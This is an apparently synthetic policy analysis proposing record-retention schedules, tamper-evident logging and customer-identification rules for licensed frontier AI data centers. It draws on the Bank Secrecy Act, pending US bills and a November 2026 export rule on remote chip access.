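# Record retention and tamper-evident logging duties for operators of frontier AI data centers

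## What the records are for and what the law requires today

A record retention duty legally requires a business to keep certain documents for a set time so that officials can read them later. US banks have such duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, and brokers and exporters have their own. Tamper-evident logging is a way of keeping records that exposes later changes and deletions, though it may not prevent them. A government that licensed very large AI data centers would need a retention duty to specify which records the operator keeps and for how long, and tamper-evident logging to give an inspector some reason to believe them.

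A *licensed facility* is a data center with so much AI computing capacity that it would need a government license to operate. The operator is the company that runs the facility. It may own the chips or only house them, and it might not be able to see what its tenants compute. The license and the duties that would come with it are hypothetical.

Records matter because the computing done in an AI data center leaves few other traces. An inspector might visit for a few days a year and could count the racks of accelerators, the chips (such as data-center GPUs) that train and run AI models. But a training job that ended in March leaves nothing to see in June, because other customers have since used the same accelerators and overwritten their memory. Apart from the model the customer took away, records are the only remaining evidence of what happened between visits.

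Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that companies that supply computing power should keep records for regulators, much as airlines keep records on passengers and banks on accounts. They say these records link computing use to real people and companies, and let investigators work out who was responsible after an incident. They also warn that AI companies' own reports may be unreliable because the companies have a growing incentive to obscure results, and that neither US nor EU rules at the time provided a practical way to carry out randomized spot checks. A duty to keep records would have the same weakness if no one inspected them.

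### An example facility

A hypothetical site has 100,000 accelerators, each running at 40 percent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Use is measured in accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the site can allocate 876 million accelerator-hours a year.

Suppose one customer trains a model on 60,000 of the accelerators for 90 days. That takes 60,000 × 90 × 24 = 129.6 million accelerator-hours, about 15 percent of the year's total. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the computing comes to

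60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

The job passes 10²⁶ operations after about 48 days. A pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would count a model above that threshold as a frontier model. The site's combined peak speed is 10²⁰ operations a second, which is exactly the threshold in an older rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed reporting on cloud providers with clusters above that speed and networking above 100 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

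### Five kinds of record

Suppose a regulator wants to reconstruct the 90-day job a year later. The *customer file* shows who the customer is, who owns it and how the operator checked this, so the regulator can tell whether the customer was allowed to use the machines. The *accelerator inventory* lists the chips, their locations and the dates they arrived and left. The regulator can use it to work out how much computing the site can do and whether any chips have gone missing.

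*Access logs* cover who entered the data halls and who signed in to the systems with administrative rights. They matter if someone has stolen the model or edited the other records. *Training workload records* show who ran a job, when, on which accelerators and with how much computing. They are the only place to find out whether anyone trained past a legal threshold. *Inference records* cover requests to finished models: which account used which model, when and how heavily. If somebody used a model to break into a hospital's network, investigators would need these records to trace the attack to an account.

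Operators already hold much of this. Heim and colleagues note that providers have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, and they think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computing a job used. Ansari lists chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout and power draw among the data that providers collect for commercial reasons, and rates their use for monitoring as possible now. Such data cannot show what a customer trained a model on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues say that checking these things requires access to the customer's code and data. Each provider also sees only its own machines, so a job spread over several providers may look small to each of them.

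An operator may also be its own customer, as when an AI developer trains models in its own data center. The company then has the strongest motive to distort the records it keeps. Heim and colleagues would not exempt such a company because it labels the work internal. A license would presumably have to take the same position and require the same customer and workload entries for the operator's own jobs as for those of outside customers.

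### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit flips about half of the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An operator could therefore keep a workload record but give a regulator its hash on the day the record was made. A year later, an inspector could hash the operator's file and compare the result with the regulator's copy. If the hashes differ, the file is not the original. A match shows that it is, but doesn't show that the original was accurate. The regulator needs to hold the hash because an operator with the only copy could edit the file and compute a new one.

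A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a private key. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to that exact file. This makes it hard for an operator to disown a record it has signed. Because a signer can backdate a document, a signature proves the date only if someone outside the operator received a copy at the time. A signature also stops being reliable evidence of who signed once someone steals the private key.

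*Attestation* is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded. A verifier can then send the chip a new random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes so that the operator can't replay an old answer. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved software. A match shows that a genuine chip was present and running known software. It doesn't show what the job was for, and it depends on trust in the manufacturer. Attestation also provides no evidence about a chip unless someone queries it.

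### How records fail

Regulators cannot yet rely on independent measurement. Ansari finds that compute rules and voluntary schemes in the EU, the US and the UK have depended on companies' self-reported figures, with no technical check on whether those figures are accurate or complete. Records go wrong in six ways, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | At the example facility | What exposes it |
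|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A clerk types 6,000 accelerators instead of 60,000 | Automatic checks at entry and comparison with bills; the operator adds a correction and leaves the old entry in place |
| False entry at the start | The operator enters the job as two unrelated jobs on 30,000 accelerators each | Evidence from a source outside the operator's control, captured while the job runs |
| Omission | The operator enters nothing | Comparison of all entries with the inventory and with electricity use |
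| Later alteration | Someone changes 60,000 to 30,000 after the job has ended | A hash that an outsider already holds |
| Deletion | Someone removes the entry | An append-only log, which shows the gap; only a second copy brings the entry back |
| Different versions for different readers | The regulator gets a log without the job, the customer's auditor a log with it | Independent witnesses who countersign one version |

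Changing a single digit, so that the record shows 30,000 accelerators, would put the job at about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ line, and take the model out of a law's reach. Hashes protect well against this. In an append-only log (many use a structure called a Merkle tree), the operator regularly computes one hash of the whole log as it stands and signs it, creating a checkpoint. Once someone outside the operator holds a checkpoint, nobody can change or remove an earlier entry without contradicting it. If nobody outside holds one, the operator can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. If the operator sends different checkpoints to the regulator and the auditor, each log will look sound by itself, so outside witnesses have to see and countersign the same checkpoint.

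A tamper-evident log does not protect against a false first entry. If the operator records one job on 60,000 accelerators as two jobs of 30,000 under two customers' names, the log will preserve the false entries, and adding up the hours won't expose them because the total is right. An inspector needs evidence that the operator did not write, such as attestations that the chips in both "jobs" ran the same software, or the customer's own accounts. A meter inside the accelerator that counted operations would be even better, but Ansari rates it as still needing research and development.

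Omission is easier to catch, at least for a job this large. The inventory implies 876 million accelerator-hours, and the entries fall 129.6 million short. The operator could record the missing hours as idle time, but busy accelerators draw far more power than idle ones, and the electric utility has its own meter readings. Ansari considers power data usable today for coarse detection, but warns that it can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Electricity bills would probably show that 60,000 supposedly idle chips were working, but not what they were working on.

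No rule can make records impossible to falsify, because a determined operator controls the building, the machines and the staff. Ansari argues for a lower standard, hardware and procedures that make tampering evident rather than ones that claim to make it impossible, and compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That standard seems right for records too, provided someone actually looks for evidence of tampering.

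### The law in December 2026

US law requires very little of this record-keeping from AI data centers as such, and no federal bill pending in early December appears to license computing facilities. An 18 November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes bills on electricity, water, model safety and shutdown powers, but none that would license facilities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest relevant rule, an interim Commerce Department export rule of 16 November on Chinese developers' renting of restricted chips in data centers abroad.

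The data-center bills are mostly about resources. Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover sites with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. If each accelerator at the example facility drew one kilowatt, cooling included, the site would need 100 megawatts, well above that threshold. Its operator would file estimates 180 days before opening, then a yearly report on water, electricity, backup power and the required distance from neighboring property. The report would not cover chips, customers or jobs.

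The bill's enforcement clauses are more useful as a precedent than its reporting list. An operator that negligently failed to report would face a penalty of up to $50,000 a day. One that knowingly failed to report, or knowingly filed a false or materially misleading report, would face up to $100,000 a day. Officials could also ask the electric and water utilities for the same facts and compare them with the operator's report. King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), reads both penalty tiers as covering misleading reports. But the text of the lower tier covers only failure to report, so an honest error in a report filed on time would carry no federal penalty. The firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

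Other proposals have the same focus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill and its Senate counterpart that would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. The Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass a bill that would make sites above 20 megawatts pay more of the grid's costs, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The House has not yet acted on it. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Representative Greg Landsman plans to merge his proposals on electricity costs, water and secrecy agreements into one bill in the Congress that opens on 3 January.

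Senator Josh Hawley's *GRID Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, comes close to requiring permission to operate. It covers private data centers of 20 megawatts or more. According to the summary on congress.wiki, existing sites on the public grid could continue for up to ten years, but only if they got a yearly certificate from the Secretary of Energy that they would not raise utility rates, or paid to offset the increase. The certificate would not restrict what an operator trains.

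The frontier-model bills regulate the developer instead. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, renewed every year. This is closer to registration than to a license, since the developer files names, owners and contacts and pays a fee. The bill's licenses are for the independent organizations that assess the largest developers. A developer would have to keep the full report of its yearly compliance audit for as long as it has a frontier model deployed plus five years, and keep anything it redacts from a publication for at least five years. The 10²⁶ count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so calculating it would require workload records from every job in a model's history.

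Part of that text is already out of date. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, and that the new bill text had not appeared a week later. Warner's companion bill on model safety would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models 21 days before release, which King & Spalding calls "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a new agency had rules for reviewing models. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention a facility license either.

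A bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna would impose criminal penalties on AI developers who disable safeguards such as logging, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The announcement left open what the logs would have to contain and how long they would have to be kept.

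## Setting retention periods: what the Bank Secrecy Act offers as a template

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to combat money laundering, and the US Treasury administers it through the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The rules under the Act specify what a bank must record and how many years it must keep those records, and a data center license could borrow much of this. The Act itself doesn't cover data centers. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) lists eleven kinds of business that must run anti-money-laundering programs, from banks and casinos to jewel dealers, and computing companies are not among them.

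### What banks must keep

The most detailed rule covers transfers of $3,000 or more. Under the federal regulation *Records Required To Be Maintained By Banks* (eCFR), the sender's bank records the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions, the receiving bank, and any details of the recipient that came with the order. The receiving bank and any bank in between also keep the payment order, so an examiner can usually compare records of the same payment from two or more banks.

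Banks also keep account statements, most checks above $100 and records of transfers abroad above $10,000. A catch-all clause covers ordinary business records needed to reconstruct a checking account. The clause states a purpose instead of listing fields, an approach that would suit computing, where any list of fields will quickly become outdated.

Banks must generally keep Bank Secrecy Act records for five years. eCFR's *Nature of records and retention period* lets them use records they already make in the course of business, and requires them to make a written record where none exists. They must store each record so that they can produce it within a reasonable time, given its age. A sender's bank must be able to find a transfer by the sender's name and, for an established customer, by account number, but can choose how to store the information. A license could require data center operators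 to be able to find any job by customer, accelerator and date. It should probably set a deadline in days for producing records, rather than a "reasonable" time.

The general rule doesn't specify when the five-year period starts. This hardly matters for a payment completed in a day, but a training job may run for months, so a license would have to state that the period starts when the job ends.

For customer records, the starting events are explicit but differ by type of record. Under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank keeps a customer's name, address and identification number (and a person's date of birth) for five years after the account closes. It keeps its notes on how it verified these details and resolved any discrepancy for five years after making the notes. If a data center under the same rule signs up and verifies a customer in January 2027, and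 the customer leaves in January 2037, the operator must keep the name until January 2042 but may discard the verification notes in January 2032. If a regulator learns in 2036 that the customer was a front, an operator that discarded the notes can produce the name but can't show how it verified the customer. A license should start both periods when the account closes.

Investigations can also outlast a fixed period. For records of foreign bank accounts, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) excludes the time between a tax indictment and the end of the case from the five-year retention period. More generally, FFIEC's *Appendix P*, a summary for bank examiners from the council of federal banking regulators, says that the Treasury or an investigator may tell a bank to keep some records longer. A data center license would need a similar provision for suspending deletion.

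Reporting is a separate duty from retention: banks keep records in case someone asks for them, but must file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN without being asked. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* gives the thresholds for these reports: none for suspected abuse by insiders, and otherwise $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect. Banks must also file a currency transaction report for cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious. They keep copies of both kinds of report for five years from filing, along with the supporting documents for suspicious activity reports.

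### What carries over to computing

Bank identity rules carry over to data centers almost unchanged, and the Commerce Department proposed identity rules for cloud providers in 2024. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the banking agencies, would extend the bank rules to issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency.

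A license for data center operators should leave out the Bank Secrecy Act's exemptions. Banks don't have to keep the record normally required for transfers of $3,000 or more when a customer moves money between its own accounts at the same bank. If a license copied that exemption, an operator wouldn't have to record its own jobs in its own data center.

Thresholds are harder to copy because computing jobs, unlike payments, have no standard form or dollar amount. At the example facility, one accelerator-hour is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a customer reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 69 million accelerator-hours. With chips twice as fast, the customer would need about 35 million. A threshold set in accelerator-hours therefore represents different amounts of computing at different sites, and it allows more computing whenever an operator upgrades to faster chips.

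It is also unclear where a job begins and ends. Training runs stop and restart, move between accounts and resume a year later as fine-tuning. Banks deal with split deposits by adding up a customer's cash transactions over one business day, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. One day of the 90-day job at the example facility is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2 percent of 10²⁶. A computing rule would have to add up months of use across every account under common control.

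If data center operators had to report suspicious activity, they would start with much less knowledge than banks have. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a September analysis in which FinCEN used 33,904 reports to link about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity to investment scams. FinCEN can turn such patterns into alerts for banks. No regulator has a comparable collection of reports for computing, and operators told only to report "suspicious" jobs would probably file almost no reports or far too many. It would be better to start with a short list of triggers, such as a customer whose owner the operator can't confirm, or usage far beyond what the contract allowed for.

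FinCEN's targeting orders are also worth copying. One order requires money services businesses in certain areas along the southwest border to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until it expires on 1 March 2027. A data center regulator could similarly order more detailed logs at one site or for one class of customer, with an end date.

All of this assumes that an examiner will ask for the records and that withholding them carries a penalty. In July 2026 Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information about its ties to the law firm behind the Panama Papers. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candor, not for the underlying conduct.

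### What the Act costs and what it yields

Apart from the constitutional challenges to the Act, most complaints concern the volume of reports. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million currency reports in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The American Bankers Association, the industry's lobby, calculates that the currency reports amount to one a year for every 16 Americans. It wants the $10,000 threshold for these reports raised to at least $30,000.

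The association has an obvious interest, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, supports much of its complaint. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) traces the $10,000 threshold to 1972 and finds that the Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation. Filings have risen about 62 percent since fiscal 2002. With an inflation adjustment, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO estimates that adjusting it would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports during the review.

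Total costs are harder to estimate. According to American Banker's *Fincen to punt advisor rule, seeks stablecoin feedback*, FinCEN projected that delaying its rule for investment advisers would save them about $1.45 billion across 2026 and 2027. That estimate covers entire compliance programs, of which recordkeeping is one part.

The reply comes mainly from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In fiscal 2025, almost 89 percent of their investigations had a Bank Secrecy Act filing associated with the main subject, and 11.7 percent began with one, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. Accounting Today reports that nearly half of the investigations opened that year had a main subject with a currency report under $20,000. A $30,000 reporting threshold would have eliminated those reports.

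The 89 percent is weaker evidence than it looks because, with more than 20 million filings a year, many people under investigation would have one whether or not it helped the case. The 11.7 percent is the better measure, and it is substantial. Neither figure measures the value of the records that banks kept, which investigators usually request once a case is open.

A license can set record-keeping and reporting duties separately. Storage is cheap and largely automatic, while someone has to write and read every report, so it makes sense to require full records but few reports. The compute threshold also needs regular review. Inflation slowly brought cash payments of lower real value under the banking rule, and cheaper computing will bring smaller developers over a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, probably much faster.

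Since 2025 the government has been loosening the banking rules:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Regulators let banks collect taxpayer numbers from third parties |
| February 2026 | FinCEN relieved banks of checking a company's owners again at each new account |
| April 2026 | FinCEN and banking agencies proposed to focus programs and supervision on higher risks |
| August 2026 | FinCEN permanently ended ownership reporting for US companies |
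| October 2026 | FinCEN withdrew proposed record rules for self-hosted crypto wallets and for services that obscure the origin of cryptocurrency |
| November 2026 | FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to cut the transfer threshold to $250 for some cross-border payments; FinCEN proposed to make February's relief permanent |

Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026) describes the first steps toward AML reform. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) covers the latest proposal, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the transfer threshold stays at $3,000. The Treasury is also considering higher reporting thresholds. None of these measures targets the five-year retention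 period.

Under the August rule, FinCEN will delete the ownership data it already holds on US companies, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026). A data center regulator trying to find out who was behind a US customer could not use that database, and would depend more on the operator's own file.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has criticized supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation." Under the April proposal, once a bank has properly set up its program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies (FinCEN 2026). Tolerating isolated lapses makes sense when banks handle enormous numbers of small payments, but at a licensed facility one missing job could be the only one that mattered. Regulators could forgive typing errors there, but they should treat even one omitted large job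 as serious.

### Choosing a period

The time limit for bringing a case is a natural minimum for a retention period. In 2024 Congress extended the limit for US sanctions violations from five years to ten, and in March 2025 the Treasury's sanctions office began requiring companies to keep records for ten years to match. Otherwise a company could have lawfully destroyed evidence halfway through the period in which it could face a penalty. The Bank Secrecy Act has a smaller gap, since banks keep most records for five years but the government has six to impose most civil penalties.

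Regulators also have to allow for late discovery. In 2023 intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen signing key to get into Exchange Online, its hosted email service, and read the mail of senior US officials. The State Department noticed in June because it paid for more detailed logs than the standard service included. In September Microsoft suggested that the intruders had got the key from a crash file created in April 2021, but admitted that it had no logs showing the theft because of its retention policies. It later acknowledged that it hadn't found a crash file containing the key. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders got the key.

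If the April 2021 date was right, 26 months passed before anyone noticed. Six months of logs would not have helped trace the theft, and two years of logs would have fallen two months short. The right log also has to exist, since a longer retention period wouldn't have helped customers whose service never recorded which messages someone had opened.

Other regimes weigh these considerations differently:

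| Regime | Records | Minimum period | Starting event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act | Most transaction records | 5 years | Not stated in the general rule |
| Bank Secrecy Act | Customer's identity | 5 years | Account closes |
| US sanctions rules | Transactions under those rules | 10 years | Transaction |
| US export rules | Export transactions | 5 years | Latest of the export, any known re-export or the end of the deal |
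| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk AI systems | 6 months | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation of those systems | 10 years | System goes on the market or into service |
| US memorandum M-21-31 (2021) | Most cybersecurity logs of federal agencies | 12 months searchable, then 18 months archived | Log entry |

The EU's two periods are far apart because documentation is a modest set of files about a product that may stay in use for years, while logs accumulate constantly and may contain personal data. Both duties fall on companies that supply high-risk systems, and users of those systems must keep logs too, but neither duty covers a data center operator as such. Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August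 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Storage cost is a poor reason for short periods, at least for records of how hard the chips worked. Suppose the example facility takes one 16-byte reading per accelerator per second. Four bytes can identify the accelerator and four the time, which leaves eight for measurements such as power draw and utilization. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the total is

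16 × 100,000 × 31,536,000 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹³ bytes,

or about 50 terabytes. One reading a minute comes to 0.84 terabytes. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, holding a year of the one-second readings costs about $15,000 a year. Backups and search indexes might multiply that several times, and it would still be trivial for a site with 100,000 accelerators.

Privacy and the risk of theft are better reasons to delete logs. A breach could expose roughly five times as much data at an operator that keeps logs for five years as at one that keeps them for one. Entry logs trace employees' movements, and inference logs show what a customer's staff used a model for and when. Even a bare list of training jobs would show a competitor when a developer was preparing a new model.

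### A schedule by type of record

These considerations point to different periods for different records:

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file, including verification notes | 10 years after the account closes | A sanctions case over the customer's true owner can start that late |
| Training workload records | 10 years after the job ends | The model may stay in use for years, and later fine-tuning adds to its total |
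| Accelerator inventory | 10 years after the chip leaves | Without it nobody can check whether old workload records are complete |
| Accelerator readings, one a second | 18 months | Covers a yearly inspection and six months of follow-up |
| Accelerator readings, one a minute | 10 years | Supports the workload records at little cost |
| Access logs | 30 months, the first 12 searchable at once | Intruders may go unnoticed for two years, but the logs track employees |
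| Inference usage metadata (account, time, model and volume) | 12 months | Allows time to trace misuse while limiting what the operator holds about users |
| Reports of suspicion and supporting documents | 5 years from filing | Follows banking practice |

A written order from the regulator or a court should suspend deletion of the records it names until the case ends. The table omits the prompts and outputs of inference requests because the first question about them is whether an operator should keep them at all.

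The ten-year period for workload records is longer than the general banking rule requires. The period is fixed because a data center operator often can't tell when a customer has retired a model. That makes it hard for an operator to use the FRONTIER Act's formula for audit reports, the model's time in use plus five years, which works for a developer. Workload records are also small, so the main drawback of keeping them is that they reveal commercial secrets.

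Once the operator deletes the one-second readings after 18 months, the regulator can't use the original file's hash to verify the one-minute readings that remain. The operator should therefore produce the one-minute series when it records the one-second readings, hash it separately and give the regulator both hashes. Eighteen months of one-second readings and ten years of one-minute readings take up about 84 terabytes, which costs roughly $25,000 a year to store at the assumed price, before backups.

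The 12-month period for inference metadata is the least certain figure in the schedule. It is a guess at how long misuse of a model goes unnoticed, and a regulator should revise it once investigators can report how often the records they needed had already been deleted.

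## Keeping customer identification files

Keeping a customer file for ten years is only useful if it identifies the right customer. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make companies that rent out computing power follow know-your-customer rules like those for banks. The companies would keep records on their customers and report high-risk ones. The rules would apply above a computing threshold high enough to exempt developers who weren't working on frontier models. Egan and Heim also argued that rented computing is easier to control than chip sales, because a provider can cut off access at any time.

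### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, published a broader plan in January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. It set no minimum account size, so it would have covered even free trials.

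Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program to gather information that National Law Review compares to what banks keep on their customers. The provider would collect a customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment. It would also record the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, with dates and times. A corporate customer would have to name its beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25 percent of it or have substantial control over it.

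Providers could check these details against documents such as passports and company registrations, or by other means such as public databases. The checks had to give the provider a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. The provider also needed a procedure for when they didn't, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely. All customers would have lost some privacy, not only foreign ones, since a provider has to ask everyone where they are from to find out who is foreign.

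The proposal also covered foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy computing from a US provider and sell it on. It would have barred US providers from dealing with resellers that lacked an equivalent identification program, and required providers to be able to show Commerce each reseller's program. Providers would also have had to keep identification records for two years after a customer's account was closed or last accessed.

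Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The proposed duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity lost its basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The identity checks are based on an older order, from January 2021.

Even commenters who shared the proposal's aim had reservations. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supports keeping foreign attackers off US clouds but argues in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, call the identity checks an important but limited step. They urge BIS to delay requiring reports on AI training until allies adopt matching rules. That seems sensible, since a developer could otherwise avoid a report by renting from a provider in another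 country.

### The November 2026 export rule

The rule now in force addresses customer identity through controls on chip exports. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that gives certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. The restricted companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

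The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips to which the restricted companies have access. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If the peak speed of the example facility's accelerators is for 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of

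1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

A customer crosses the export rule's threshold at 751 accelerators, less than 1 percent of the site's total. Running at 40 percent of their peak, 751 accelerators would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The export rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model as the FRONTIER Act defines it.

An operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Whether to add unrelated customers together is less clear. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 accelerators each would have 6.4 million TPP apiece and 12.8 million together. Katten's *Commerce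 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes counting the access that restricted companies receive, which could mean all of them together. Until BIS settles this, an operator should calculate both totals.

The most important provision for record-keeping is a note to section 744.24, which requires a chip seller to obtain information about a foreign data center's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A foreign operator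 with poor customer files may therefore have trouble buying more chips.

If a data center starts giving restricted companies access above the threshold after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator or owner needs a license even if it had no part in the original sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers shipping without a license must warn recipients of this. Data centers that were already providing such access have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

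BIS lists part 762, the recordkeeping part of the export regulations, among the parts the new rule amends. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects sellers to keep records of the data center's customer checks, but gives no separate retention period for them. The general five-year period for export records presumably applies.

None of this applies to a data center inside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company could rent 751 accelerators in Texas without triggering section 744.24. A facility license would have to include its own customer rules to cover such rentals.

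### Can Commerce regulate rented computing?

BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale contrasts this guidance with the new rule and doubts that BIS has the authority for all of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use through cloud services, which Congress has not passed. The bill's supporters evidently thought the existing law left a gap, and anyone challenging the rule would no doubt point this out.

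BIS can reasonably defend part of the rule. US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A data center that starts renting its chips to a Chinese developer has arguably changed the chips' end use, even though they stay in their racks. Conditions on new shipments are also not unusual. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China on the condition that the recipient uses rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

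The 90-day deadline is harder to defend, because it applies to chips already abroad and services already running. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition those licenses would lift. BIS also claims that a 2023 control has always required a license for chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including one that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies in violation to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable."

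The administration may have been divided over the rule. BIS (2026) said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed. A court could uphold the duties on chip sellers but reject the license for operators. A domestic facility license would avoid the dispute if Congress wrote the customer checks into the statute.

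### A file that has to stay current

Suppose the example facility were in Norway, and a company in Singapore rented 5,000 of its accelerators in January 2027. Although the accelerators total 80 million TPP, the operator needs no license because the customer has no restricted owner. If a Chinese company buys the customer in March 2028, then on BIS's reading the operator needs a license to continue, even if the staff, chips and contract stay the same. An identity check from January 2027 would not show the change of ownership.

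The customer's work can change too. Holland & Knight notes that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. The Singapore company could therefore bring the operator under the rule by taking on a Chinese client, even without a sale.

For these reasons the file should be a dated history. An operator that overwrites the old owner's name with the new one can no longer show who owned the customer when a particular job ran. Each change should be a new entry, with the date it took effect and the date the operator learned of it. The gap between the dates matters because the seller's liability, at least, depends on what it knew at the time.

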